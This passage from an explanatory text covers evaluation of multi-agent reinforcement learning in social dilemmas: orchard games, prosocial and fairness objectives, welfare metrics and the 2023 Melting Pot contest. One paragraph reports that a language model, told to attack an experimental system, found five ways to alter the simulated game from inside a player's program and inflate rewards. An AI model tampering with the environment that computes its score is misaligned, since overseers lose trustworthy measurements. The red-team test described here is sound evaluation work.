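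Shot counts taken during training include random shots, because the agents chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1. With eight possible actions, an agent that never fires on purpose would still fire on average once every 80 steps by the end of training, or about 12 times in an episode. A tester who counts shots during training should compare them with this baseline.

Players in Gathering also cannot permanently deplete the apples, because every apple grows back whatever they do. An attack can only shift apples from one player to another or waste time. The effects of attacks are less obvious in a game where the apples can be permanently depleted.

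### Twelve agents in a shared orchard

Later in 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* described such a game. Twelve agents, each with its own deep Q-network, shared an orchard in which apples grew back only near other apples. The chance of regrowth per step was 0.1 with more than four apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none. Hitting another agent with the beam gave neither agent a reward or penalty.

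The researchers first trained one agent alone on a small map, where even a player moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The agent learned to harvest almost optimally without destroying the orchard. This control shows that the learning algorithm could discover restraint when restraint increased the agent's own return.

With twelve agents on a larger map, training took the course outlined in the previous section, which falls into three phases:

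| Phase | Training episodes | Orchard | Efficiency | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | Apples plentiful throughout | Close to its eventual peak | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Bare by about step 500 at the worst point | Falls to less than half its starting level | Drops sharply | Still high |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Survives to the end | Recovers to slightly above its starting level | Recovers to slightly above its starting level | Falls steadily |

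Peace rose at first because the agents gained no benefit from firing and soon stopped. A tester who ended the run at episode 800 would have seen a high collective return and little fighting. The only warning was that sustainability was already falling as the agents harvested earlier and earlier.

Agents began fighting when apples became scarce, and later also fought when apples were plentiful. Fighting removed harvesters from the game, so the orchard could recover even if no agent harvested with more restraint.

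A run without the beam supports this explanation. Final sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

The fighting helped the group only up to a point. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to compare policies that used the beam with policies that didn't. After 3,000 training episodes, a player got a higher return by using the beam whatever the others did, so all twelve players had an incentive to fire. But the average return across all players was highest when five fired and seven didn't.

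### Fencing off the orchard

The researchers then tested whether agents would use the beam to claim territory. They gave it to one of the twelve agents and recorded each agent's return and its range, measured as the variance of its position. The armed agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It kept rivals out and generally harvested its own area sustainably. The eleven unarmed agents generally exhausted the rest of the orchard.

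There is strong evidence that an agent holds a territory if it stays in a small area, earns a high return and hits rivals that approach. A small range alone would not be enough, since the agent might not have learned to explore.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and three versions of the map had the same apples in the same places but different interior walls. In the first version, each of four regions had one entrance. In the second, each region had three entrances, and the third had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal where an agent could more easily keep others out. Since the apples did not differ, the walls were the likely cause.

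Doing best early in training gave an agent a later advantage on the single-entrance maps from the previous section, but not on the maps with extra entrances or no walls.

### When exclusion preserves the resource

The armed agent kept part of the orchard alive by excluding the other agents from its territory, which left them to compete for the rest. This makes sustainability an awkward measure of how well the group did here.

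One interpretation is that ownership solves the dilemma. An owner can expect to eat whatever grows back, so it has almost the same incentives as the single agent that learned restraint. Perolat and colleagues point out that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and in laboratory games with human players. On this view, open access is the problem, and keeping others out makes restraint worthwhile.

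The other interpretation is that ownership itself is the harm, because it denies other players access to the territory's apples even if it seems to conserve them. The excluded players never agreed to the arrangement, and the game has no way to compensate them. They also crowd into a smaller area, where they may exhaust the apples sooner.

The sustainability score can rise when an owner excludes other players, simply because those players drop out of the average. Suppose one owner in a group of twelve collects apples evenly through a 1,000-step episode, with a mean harvest time of 500. The other eleven strip the rest of the map and have a mean harvest time of 100. Sustainability is the average of these times across players, (500 + 11 × 100) ÷ 12, or about 133. If the owner then shuts the others out completely, and the tester leaves players without a harvest out of the average, sustainability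 rises to 500 even though eleven players collect nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues' results for seven agents in Commons Harvest show how far the measures can separate in practice:

| What the agents learned from | Collective return | Sustainability | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own rewards only | 211 | 46 | 27.9 | 30.1 |
| Their own and the others' actual rewards | 657 | 195 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
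| Their own rewards and estimates of the others' | 416 | 195 | 8.5 | 35.9 |

In the second group, one agent collected about 560 of the 657 points. The other six averaged about 16 each, compared with 30 per agent in the group whose agents learned only from their own rewards. Sustainability and collective return rose sharply, but most agents collected fewer points. The third group had the same sustainability as the second but a much less unequal division of points, so sustainability could not distinguish the two groups.

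The second group's returns do not show that the rich agent kept the others out by force, although Mohamed and colleagues call this group a monopoly. An agent loses 50 points each time it is hit, and the poorest agent ended close to zero, so it can't have been hit many times. These agents also benefited when others earned more, which gave them a reason to leave apples for someone else. Voluntary withdrawal is therefore at least as plausible as exclusion. A record of attacks and the agents' positions would help settle the question.

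Four further measures help a tester decide between the two interpretations of ownership:

- **The excluded players' returns with and without exclusion.** The tester can train a comparable group without the beam. If non-owners earn more when someone owns the orchard, perhaps because apples spread beyond the territory, ownership benefits them too.
- **The effective number of harvesters.** This uses the formula for cleaners, with shares of the harvest instead of shares of the work. It is below 1.4 in the second group above. In a group where all seven agents hold equally productive plots, it would be 7.
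- **The stock inside and outside each territory.** A healthy orchard inside and bare ground outside means that exclusion has saved only the owner's part.
- **Changes of ownership between episodes.** A territory that passes from player to player can give everyone a similar return over time, while a permanent owner leaves the same players out in every episode.

Whether exclusion appears to harm the excluded players can depend on the baseline. They may do better than they would in an orchard that everyone strips bare, but far worse than they would if all players shared it with restraint. The tester should compare their returns with both. The tester can estimate the returns from sharing by having one program control all players and aim for a high, evenly divided harvest.

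### A diagnostic table

More than one failure can occur in the same episode, as when the armed agent excluded its rivals and they depleted what remained. Each row therefore needs its own check:

| Failure | Expected pattern in the measures | Event record that confirms it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Contributors have the lowest returns; collective return falls if too few contribute | The same players do most of the work over many episodes, while others take the benefit and contribute little even when more work is needed | Enough players are already contributing; roles rotate; some players have not learned how their work helps |
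| Depletion | Collective return and sustainability are low; returns may still be equal | The stock collapses well before the end, and players take the last apples of one patch after another | The harvest came too late in the episode to matter; the agents cannot harvest sustainably even alone |
| Exclusion | Equality and the lowest return are low; peace is low if players use force | The same players suffer most of the hits or stay away from the resource, while others hold a small area around it | Absent players are working elsewhere, cannot find the resource or leave it voluntarily |
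| Exclusion that preserves the resource | Sustainability is high and collective return respectable, but the lowest return is near zero | The stock stays healthy inside a defended area, and few players harvest there | Ownership rotates; every player has a productive plot; non-owners earn more than they would without owners |

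## Comparing agents trained on their own return with agents trained on the group's

An event record shows what agents did to one another, but not whether their training objective caused it. Agents that strip an orchard may be competently pursuing their own return, or they may have learned badly and would have stripped it under any objective. To test this directly, evaluators can train the same kind of agent twice, once on its own return and once on the group's mean return, with the same game, learning algorithm and amount of training. If training on the group's return leaves the group better off, individual return was a harmful proxy objective in that game.

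### Melting Pot's experiment of 2021

Leibo and colleagues ran this test for the first version of Melting Pot with the learning algorithms A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. In each of the 21 substrates, each algorithm trained one agent per player for a billion steps. "Selfish" agents learned from their own reward, and prosocial agents learned from the mean reward of all players. Zero-sum games had no prosocial version, because the mean reward there is always zero.

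Prosocial agents had lower focal per-capita return overall, but in Clean Up they were the only agents that did significantly better than agents acting at random. In one Clean Up scenario with free-riders, four selfish OPRE agents earned nothing, while four prosocial ones earned 18.7 each.

The overall result is weaker evidence for training on individual return than it seems, because the score favours selfish agents. Suppose one prosocial focal agent visits seven bots. Its training gave its own reward a weight of one eighth, but the focal per-capita return gives that reward full weight and leaves out the bots' rewards. If the agent gives up 1 point so that each bot gains 1, it raises the group's total by 6 but lowers its own score.

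Chance may also have affected individual results, since each version of each algorithm had only one training run per substrate.

### Learning from a shared reward

Leibo and colleagues give two reasons why agents can find it hard to learn from the group's mean return. One is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a reward. Suppose the returns of N players fluctuate independently, each with standard deviation σ, and an agent tries a new action. How easily it can detect a benefit depends on the size of the benefit relative to the fluctuations:

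| Effect of the action | Ratio when learning from own return | Ratio when learning from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to the agent's own return only | 1 ÷ σ | 1 ÷ (σ√N) |
| Adds 1 to every player's return | 1 ÷ σ | √N ÷ σ |

Averaging returns over N players divides the fluctuations by √N, but it divides a benefit to a single player by N. The number of trials an agent needs is proportional to the inverse square of the ratio of benefit to fluctuations. With seven players, a prosocial agent therefore needs seven times as many trials as a selfish one to learn that eating an apple is beneficial, but only a seventh as many to learn that an action helping everyone is. The calculation assumes that players' returns fluctuate independently, whereas in Clean Up they rise and fall together with the state of the river. Still, it suggests why prosocial training could help in Clean Up and hurt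 in games where agents mainly need to master an individual skill.

The other reason is the "lazy agent" problem. Under a shared reward, an agent that does nothing still collects its share of what the others earn. If one of two cooks has already learned to make soup, the other's clumsy first attempts block the way and lower the shared reward, so it learns to stand still and never becomes useful. Even trained agents can lower their scores by getting in the way. In one cooking scenario of version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues found that a random agent outscored all the trained ones because it stayed out of the bots' way.

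### Prosocial agents among defectors

In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky (a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones), prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in self-play as the selfish versions. With unfamiliar co-players, the prosocial agents' scores fell closer to those of random agents. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had trained only with one another and so had learned only cooperative strategies, which defectors could exploit.

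The experiment therefore changed two things at once. A prosocial agent has a different objective, and it also trains only with other prosocial agents. Either difference could explain its weakness against defectors.

Training an agent on the group's return can make it exploitable because of the objective alone. With version 2.0's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 and the defector gets 5, a total of 5. If both defect, each gets 1, a total of 2. An agent that maximises the group's mean should therefore cooperate even with defectors, however much it has practised against them. The same is true in any game where S + T is greater than 2P.

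To separate the two causes, a tester could train prosocial agents in mixed groups that include defectors. If the prosocial agents then stop cooperating with defectors in games where S + T is less than 2P, their earlier weakness came from inexperience with defectors.

### Effects on the background players

The background per-capita return gives the opposite ranking from the focal score. On average, the bots earned more alongside the prosocial version of each algorithm than alongside the selfish version. This is expected of agents trained to raise other players' rewards, but it confirms that the training carried over to players they had never met.

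Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking were exceptions. The prosocial agents had done poorly there in training and in universalization mode, which Leibo and colleagues interpret as a sign of lazy agents, and agents that have not learned the task make bad partners. This explanation is less convincing for Collaborative Cooking, because no agent of either version did better than chance there in training.

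The prosocial agents usually did not make the bots' returns less equal, apart from the slight effect in Chicken described earlier.

To find out whether the whole group gained, a tester has to add the raw returns of both populations, because neither score measures this. If three prosocial visitors each earn 10 less than selfish ones would have, and the four bots each earn 10 more, the group gains 10.

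### The version 2.0 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger suite, with three training runs per substrate instead of one. They gave all three algorithms a component that adjusts for differences in reward scale, which only V-MPO had before, and renamed A3C as ACB. ACB then moved from last place to first, so a modest technical change was enough to change the ranking.

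Prosocial agents again scored lower overall and were the only ones to learn Clean Up. This time they also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Commons Harvest: Open and Commons Harvest: Partnership. The Stag Hunt result contradicts the one from 2021. The new component, the additional scenarios or the larger number of runs could explain the difference. Agapiou and colleagues also warn that they did not tune each algorithm carefully.

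The overall average is also the wrong figure for judging the proxy, because it includes many games that are not social dilemmas. In most of the dilemmas named above, agents trained on the group's return scored better, even when the score counted only the focal players. Elsewhere, the shared reward mostly made learning harder. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well across the whole suite, an agent would need to balance self-interest and prosociality according to circumstances.

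### Inequity aversion

Another weakness of the group's mean return as an objective is that it ignores how the reward is divided. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on it in Clean Up, and in all ten runs one agent did the cleaning while the other ate the apples. Equality was 0.06, meaning that one agent earned almost all the reward.

Several objectives lie between an agent's own return and the group's. The best known is inequity aversion, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues adapted from behavioural economics in 2018. As Demir and colleagues restate it, agent i learns from the modified reward

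r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − (α ÷ (N − 1)) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β ÷ (N − 1)) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The first penalty applies when the agent is behind others and the second when it is ahead. The quantity e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t).

If γλ is 0.95, for instance, an apple counts about half as much after 14 steps.

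Suppose four agents have running totals of 6, 2, 2 and 2, and both α and β are 0.1. The leader is 4 ahead of each of the others, so it loses 0.4 per step. Each of the others is 4 behind the leader and level with the other two, so it loses 0.13. The leader can reduce its penalty by eating less or by helping the others eat more. An agent that is behind can reduce its penalty by eating more, but also by hitting the leader with a beam.

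Hughes, Leibo and colleagues reported that inequity aversion improves cooperation. According to Mohamed and colleagues, aversion to being ahead makes agents share the cleaning in Clean Up, and aversion to being behind gives agents in Commons Harvest a reason to punish those who take too much.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In Mohamed and colleagues' Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents produced the average collective return of −1,935 mentioned earlier. The agents could see at every step who was ahead, and they either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In Clean Up, a strong penalty for being ahead stopped the agents from eating, so the researchers had to use a weak one. The strong penalty failed because an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat.

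### Correcting for unequal players

Inequity aversion also relies on the assumption that unequal rewards mean unequal conduct. Demir and colleagues tested this in the unequal versions of Coins and Commons Harvest described earlier. In a Harvest game with ten agents, five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. The low earners fell behind whatever they did, and were penalized so heavily for it that they stopped moving. The high earners then ate the remaining apples.

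A related method, social value orientation, gives each agent a target ratio between its own reward and the others' average. In the same game, both types fired equally often with this method, but the high earners spent more time removed from play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting them, because removing a high earner narrows the gap in rewards and the fairness objective therefore rewarded it.

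Their correction has three parts:

1. **Rescaling.** The method applies the payoff rescaling described earlier to each agent's running total, using the lowest and highest values so far.
2. **Individual weights.** A factor φᵢ multiplies the penalties, and the designer sets it higher for agents whose actions have larger effects, such as those with a wider beam.
3. **Local information.** An agent learns how others are doing only from agents it can see, which also pass on their latest estimates of agents out of view.

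With these changes, both types of agent in the Coins game with unequal rewards learned to collect only coins of their own colour, and did so faster than with ordinary inequity aversion. Agents trained on their own return took every coin and ended with an average return of zero. In Harvest, the corrected methods raised returns and removed the difference in time-outs between high and low earners. Demir and colleagues present these results as learning curves. The agents learned about as well from local information as from full access to everyone's rewards.

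However, the rescaling can hide one agent's exclusion by another, because its upper limit is the most an agent has earned so far, which may be less than it could earn. Suppose one agent's running total has ranged from 0 to 10 and now stands at 5, while another's has ranged from 0 to 1 and stands at 0.5. Both totals rescale to 0.5, so neither agent incurs a penalty. That is the right result if the second agent earns less per apple, but the numbers would be the same if the first agent had kept the second out of the orchard. Testers should therefore also use raw returns and an event record to judge agents trained this way.

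### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues combine a concern for the other player's return with a concern for equality. For two players, the agent maximises

u = (α × R_self^ρ + (1 − α) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

This is the welfare formula from the earlier section with unequal weights. The weight α is the agent's selfishness, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equal returns. For Clean Up the researchers chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If two players divide 200 points, the agent values the possible divisions as follows:

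| Own return | Other's return | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 50 | 71 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 111 |
| 0 | 200 | 34 |

The agent prefers getting somewhat less than the other player to getting the same amount, but it places little value on a division in which either player gets nothing. The formula uses expected future returns instead of past rewards, so it does not treat a player who is cleaning now and will eat later as poor.

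Wei and colleagues compared four objectives in a two-player Clean Up game whose cleaning beam fails half the time, with ten training runs for each. Their measures, converted here to totals for a 1,000-step episode, were:

| Objective | Collective return | Equality (with 2(N − 1)) | Cleaning actions | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 120 | 0.34 | 180 | 0 |
| Group's mean return | 180 | 0.06 | 280 | 0 |
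| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 170 | 2 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 300 | 9 |

The last column counts an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode. Training on the group's mean return raised the collective return by half compared with training on individual return, but made its division among agents much less equal. The combined objective did better on both measures. Agents trained on it cleaned only slightly more than those trained on the group's mean return, so most of its advantage came from dividing the work.

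The researchers then varied the altruism parameter, α, and the fairness parameter, ρ, separately in Clean Up. Lowering α made agents clean more and share the cleaning more evenly, but at very low values both equality and the sharing of work collapsed. Lowering ρ hardly affected the total amount of cleaning but spread the work and the rewards more evenly.

Fairness mattered less in Harvest, where players can easily earn equal returns while destroying the orchard together. The combined objective produced a collective return of 720, compared with 580 for the group's mean, 490 for individual return and 430 for inequity aversion. Agents trained on their own return had the highest equality, 0.99. These figures come from a single random seed, so they are much weaker evidence than the results from ten runs in Clean Up.

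The comparison may also favour the new objective. Wei and colleagues searched for good values of α and ρ but report no such search for the weights in inequity aversion. The results for inequity aversion varied widely, with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 600. All the comparisons with other objectives used only two players. Wei and colleagues trained groups of five in Harvest, but only to test different values of ρ. Values from 1 to −1 made no significant difference. Performance was better at −10 but still declined during training.

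### Estimating how others are doing

All these objectives need to know the other agents' rewards, at least during training. A car from one manufacturer has no access to the reward function of another manufacturer's car. Mohamed and colleagues therefore replace the others' rewards with estimates, in three steps:

1. Each agent trains a network to predict its own reward from what it observes and does.
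2. It applies this network to the observations and actions of other agents, which it receives during training. The result is the reward it would have earned in their place.
3. It enters these estimates into an existing formula, such as inequity aversion or a simpler "benevolent" objective that adds a multiple of the others' average reward to its own.

The researchers call these preferences self-referenced because the agent judges others by its own rewards. An optional look-ahead adds an estimate of what each agent will earn later, so an agent cleaning beside a recovering orchard no longer looks poor. The estimates can be added to the agent's reward or used only to calculate which actions to reinforce.

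The researchers tuned each method on three training runs, then did eight new runs with the chosen settings. In Escape Room, agents trained on their own return earned 0 and never pulled the lever. The best self-referenced agents reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents with access to the true rewards.

In Clean Up, self-referenced inequity aversion with the look-ahead produced the evenly shared result described earlier. Its poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent under inequity aversion with true rewards. But the version with true rewards had no look-ahead, which is a more likely reason for the difference than the use of estimated rewards. The comparison therefore does not show that estimated rewards work better than true ones.

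With true rewards, the benevolent objective, which resembles prosocial training, produced the group of eaters and cleaners from the previous section. The poorest agent in that group earned nothing, which Melting Pot's mean score could miss. When the reinforcement calculation used estimates instead of true rewards, the poorest agent's return rose to 83, although the two poorest agents still did most of the cleaning.

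In Commons Harvest, agents with self-referenced benevolence collected less in total than those with true rewards, but divided it more evenly. The researchers attribute the lower total to poor estimates, because the large penalty for being hit dominated what the prediction network learned.

Two further experiments tested the limits of the method. In the first, agents could see only a 15 × 15 window. Cooperation in Clean Up collapsed under inequity aversion with the look-ahead, because agents reacted to differences in future returns that didn't exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. The benevolent objective, which used estimates only in the reinforcement calculation, maintained full production with the same window. In the second experiment, two of five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The poorest agent still did better than under true rewards, and the collective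 return was similar. But all agents ate about the same number of apples, so the two that valued apples more received about twice the return.

### Welfare measures as feedback and as a target

A more direct approach is to give the welfare measures to whatever designs the agents. In the March 2026 experiment described earlier, Gallego asked language models only for programs with a high mean reward, but also gave them the social measures. In Clean Up, this information raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average equality from 0.13 to 0.54 and its sustainability from 386 to 433. It also raised the model's efficiency, as reported earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6's efficiency rose from 1.14 to 1.37.

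With the mean reward alone, the models also wrote programs with fixed cleaning roles and, in Gathering, elaborate rules for combat. With the social measures, their programs adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution and divided Gathering's map into territories without any attacks.

In May 2026, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, made a welfare measure the explicit target. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acted as a researcher. It rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions for the model that writes the programs, and kept a change only if it improved the target. The target was either the collective return or the lowest return. The table gives averages for ten players in Clean Up, where each cleaning action costs the cleaner 1, with efficiency converted to a total for 1,000 steps:

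| Program writer | Target | Collective return | Equality (with 2N) | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (starting version) | 1,930 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Collective return | 3,200 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lowest return | 3,160 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None (starting version) | 860 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Collective return | 3,120 | 0.66 | −196 |
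| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest return | 2,570 | 0.91 | 179 |

Optimising the collective return raised it sharply and also raised equality, but the worst-off player's return fell. The programs assigned some players to clean permanently, and these players lost reward with every cleaning action. Optimising the lowest return fixed this but reduced the collective return by 1% for Gemini and 18% for Sonnet. With only two runs per setting, the size of these reductions is uncertain, but the difference in lowest returns is far too large to be due to chance.

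All four runs that targeted the lowest return introduced an explicit fairness mechanism, and none of the four that targeted the collective return did. Three used a rota, in which a player's position is the remainder when its number plus the number of completed shifts is divided by the number of players. If positions 0 and 1 clean, players 0 and 1 take the first shift and players 9 and 0 the second. In the fourth run, all players switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on the pollution. Gathering needed no such mechanism. Its players face identical conditions, and optimising the collective return alone brought equality to at least 0.96 on average.

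These results show how strongly the choice of welfare measure shapes a design. They do not show that self-interested agents will cooperate if a developer measures welfare. One program controls all ten players, which, as Gallego acknowledges, turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. The experiments also included no unfamiliar co-players.

Equality also rose without useful cooperation in one of Gallego's comparison runs, which used a method that rewrites only the instructions, with Sonnet as the program writer and the lowest return as the target. Every player cleaned and nobody ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but the collective return was −2,870. The published averages imply a lowest return of about −300 in that run, so the failure was visible in the target measure but not in equality.

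Deliberate manipulation is harder to catch. Gallego found no sign of it in the ordinary runs of the March experiment or when he inspected the final designs from May. But when he instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the March system, it found five ways to alter the simulated game from within a player's program. These attacks multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the social measures. More welfare measures give no protection if a program can change the data used to compute them. The tester needs to run the game in a separate process that players' programs cannot modify, and take every return and event from that process.

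## Detecting scores won at other players' expense

If a score counts only some of the players, an agent can take returns from the others and earn a score that overstates its cooperation, without tampering with the game. Entrants did this in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, which the Cooperative AI Foundation ran with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind. Some of the highest-ranked entries cooperated mainly with their own members.

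### Scenarios, teams and ranking

The contest used four of the games described earlier: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. Each team submitted a focal population for every game. The ranking used only the normalised focal per-capita return. AIcrowd announced that it would average this return over each game's scenarios and then over the four games. A score above 1 meant an entry had beaten the best published baseline.

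Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 for most entries | 23 | 8 |

Teams saw their practice scores on 12 of the held-out scenarios and could revise their agents for ten days, so about a quarter of the final test was not entirely new to them. They never saw the code of any held-out scenario or a description of its bots.

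Reports of the contest's size vary because they count different things. The contest report mentions more than 100 teams, while the Cooperative AI Foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. Neither source explains why only 73 teams appear in the development phase, though submissions that failed to run might account for some of the difference. Twenty-three of those teams reached the final, where each could enter up to three submissions. The later statistical analysis refers to all 23 teams, but its tables cover 26 entries from only 12.

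### Telling members from strangers

The rules allowed no messages between agents, but players could see one another move. All focal players in an episode came from the same team, so a team could program them to begin with a routine that no stranger was likely to perform. Players that recognised the routine could then treat teammates and strangers differently.

Trivedi and colleagues say that first place went to a set of hand-written policies, one for each game. Their description matches team Marlshmallows' entry in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. In Territory: Rooms, this team's players begin by turning on the spot and firing their painting beam in a fixed sequence, so a neighbour that does something else must not be one of the team's own.

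At the start, a player can usually see only four of the other eight, so the team added a greeting for later meetings. When two members first see each other, both fire the painting beam. A member has at most eight others to greet, so the program also treats any player that fires this beam more than eight times as a stranger.

Team rookie tried to mark its players in Allelopathic Harvest by having them turn blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were all one colour. But the team's display software had swapped red and blue. The team noticed on the last day of the contest and did poorly in that game.

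MeltingTeam thought its agents should ideally cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defect against strangers. It couldn't find a way for them to recognize strangers in the images that players receive, so it trained them simply to cooperate. The bots that met these agents were probably better off than they would have been if the agents could recognize them as strangers.

### Taking rooms and starting the cleaners

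How a team uses this information matters more than the recognition itself. In Territory: Rooms, the Marlshmallows players claim free walls and walls that strangers own. From step 70 they also break through walls to reach more of them. If they can get to a stranger, they try to hit it while staying out of its line of fire, attacking during the delay after each of its shots. Removing a stranger frees all its walls, so a group whose members don't fight each other can take over one room after another.

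Trivedi and colleagues show an episode in which two focal players remove the only bot and then divide the territory between them. Measures of peace and inequality that cover only the focal players would be misleading here, because they would reflect the peace between the two survivors and leave out the bot's removal.

The same team's Clean Up program is harder to fault. Its players first line up at the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others go to eat. One cleaner leaves for the orchard once it has seen at least two other players in the water within 20 steps, and the other leaves once it has seen at least three. Each cleaner also leaves if it finds no dirt for 20 steps, and returns if it sees no apples for three steps.

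Team monkey_king also used a line-up, with roles that depended on how many members arrived by step 30:

| Members in the line | Always clean | Clean when needed | Eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | The rest |

This solves the problem of fixed specialists described earlier, because identical programs can divide the work among however many of them are present.

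The contest report describes a Clean Up scenario in which the bots start cleaning when a focal player does. The focal players line up, one of them cleans to trigger the bots, and then the focal players all eat while the bots clean. Several such bots could keep one another cleaning after the focal player has left, since each still sees somebody cleaning.

Trivedi and colleagues note that this outcome is not necessarily antisocial. Two cleaners are enough for the whole group, and without a starter there might be no apples at all, so the Clean Up strategy can increase the group's total return while dividing it unfairly. In Territory: Rooms, the invaders permanently destroy walls and take income that a stranger was already earning, which can reduce the total as well as divide it unfairly.

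The winning entry did not reliably cooperate even with its own members. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its players preferred red resources, which represent defection according to monkey_king's description. Suppose two players each start with one resource of each kind and collect two red ones. With the payoffs given earlier, each earns 1.69 when they meet, whereas each would have earned 2.69 if both had collected two green ones instead. Trivedi and colleagues found this entry the weakest of the eight they profiled in that game. It still won the contest for cooperative agents because its high scores in other games made up for this weakness.

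Whether a program was hand-written or learned did not determine how hostile it was. Monkey_king's hand-written players cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and switched to defection only after others defected repeatedly. Team Tess-v1, which used reinforcement learning, rewarded its agents 0.75 for capturing a wall in Territory: Rooms and 1 for removing another player.

### Focal and background returns

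Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal and background returns of the top twelve teams. Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, and the problem was especially severe for hand-written policies. The organisers had expected that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, but they had not considered how people would use it when writing policies by hand.

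The charts for this comparison give no exact values, so they do not establish how much the bots lost for each point the focal players gained. The comparison also has no reference run without the focal players. Comparing teams in the same scenario, as described earlier, can still show which team left the bots with less, but the bots might have earned more with neither team present.

Averages over all scenarios are less useful, because some bots earn little no matter who they play with. A bot in Territory: Rooms that does nothing presumably earns nothing whether or not another player attacks it. The recorded episodes are therefore important evidence, because they show focal players removing a stranger, which a low average alone could not establish.

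### The interquartile mean

A few lucky episodes can raise a team's average, so Trivedi and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the interquartile mean. This measure discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the middle half. The following focal returns from eight episodes are invented:

| Team | Returns, in ascending order | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
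| A | 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 75 | 20 | 12.5 |
| B | 16, 17, 18, 18, 18, 18, 19, 20 | 18 | 18 |

One exceptional episode can put team A ahead on the mean while team B leads on the interquartile mean. In the contest, the order of the teams was the same on both measures, although the gaps were smaller on the interquartile mean, so extreme episodes did not determine the ranking.

The interquartile mean does not show how a team earned its returns. If team B earns its 18 points by removing a stranger in every episode, its score is just as stable as if it had cooperated. The 95% confidence intervals in the contest report, which overlapped very little, have the same limitation. They are evidence that some teams reliably earned more than others, but not that those teams cooperated more.

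The interquartile mean of the background return could even hide harm. Suppose a bot earns 20 in seven episodes and 0 in the eighth, when the focal players attack it. Its mean is 17.5, but its interquartile mean is 20 because the calculation drops the episode with the attack. A tester looking for rare harm should keep the worst episodes and examine them individually.

### Inferring abilities from scores

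In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the social abilities behind the scores. They began with 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following a convention, which the contest's organisers had marked as present or absent in each scenario.

The labels for partner choice, time pressure and ostracism appeared in exactly the same scenarios, and the labels for teaching and sanctioning also matched each other. Removing duplicates left 13 demands. The researchers then kept only the seven associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand makes a task harder. These were welcoming newcomers, visiting, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

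They fitted a separate Bayesian model to each of the 26 entries. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it in light of the data. For scenario i and demand j, the model calculates

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ) × ρ + δᵢⱼ × θⱼ,

and multiplies the results for all seven demands:

Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δᵢⱼ | 1 if the scenario makes the demand, 0 if not |
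| θⱼ | The entry's ability to meet demand j, between 0 and 1 |
| ρ | The entry's "base chance", which replaces the ability when the demand is absent |
| Λᵢ | The entry's expected score in the scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The model multiplies the factors, so strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another. Observed scores vary around Λᵢ, with the spread set by another parameter, ν. The prior on each ability is uniform, while the prior on the base chance favors high values, with a mean of 0.83.

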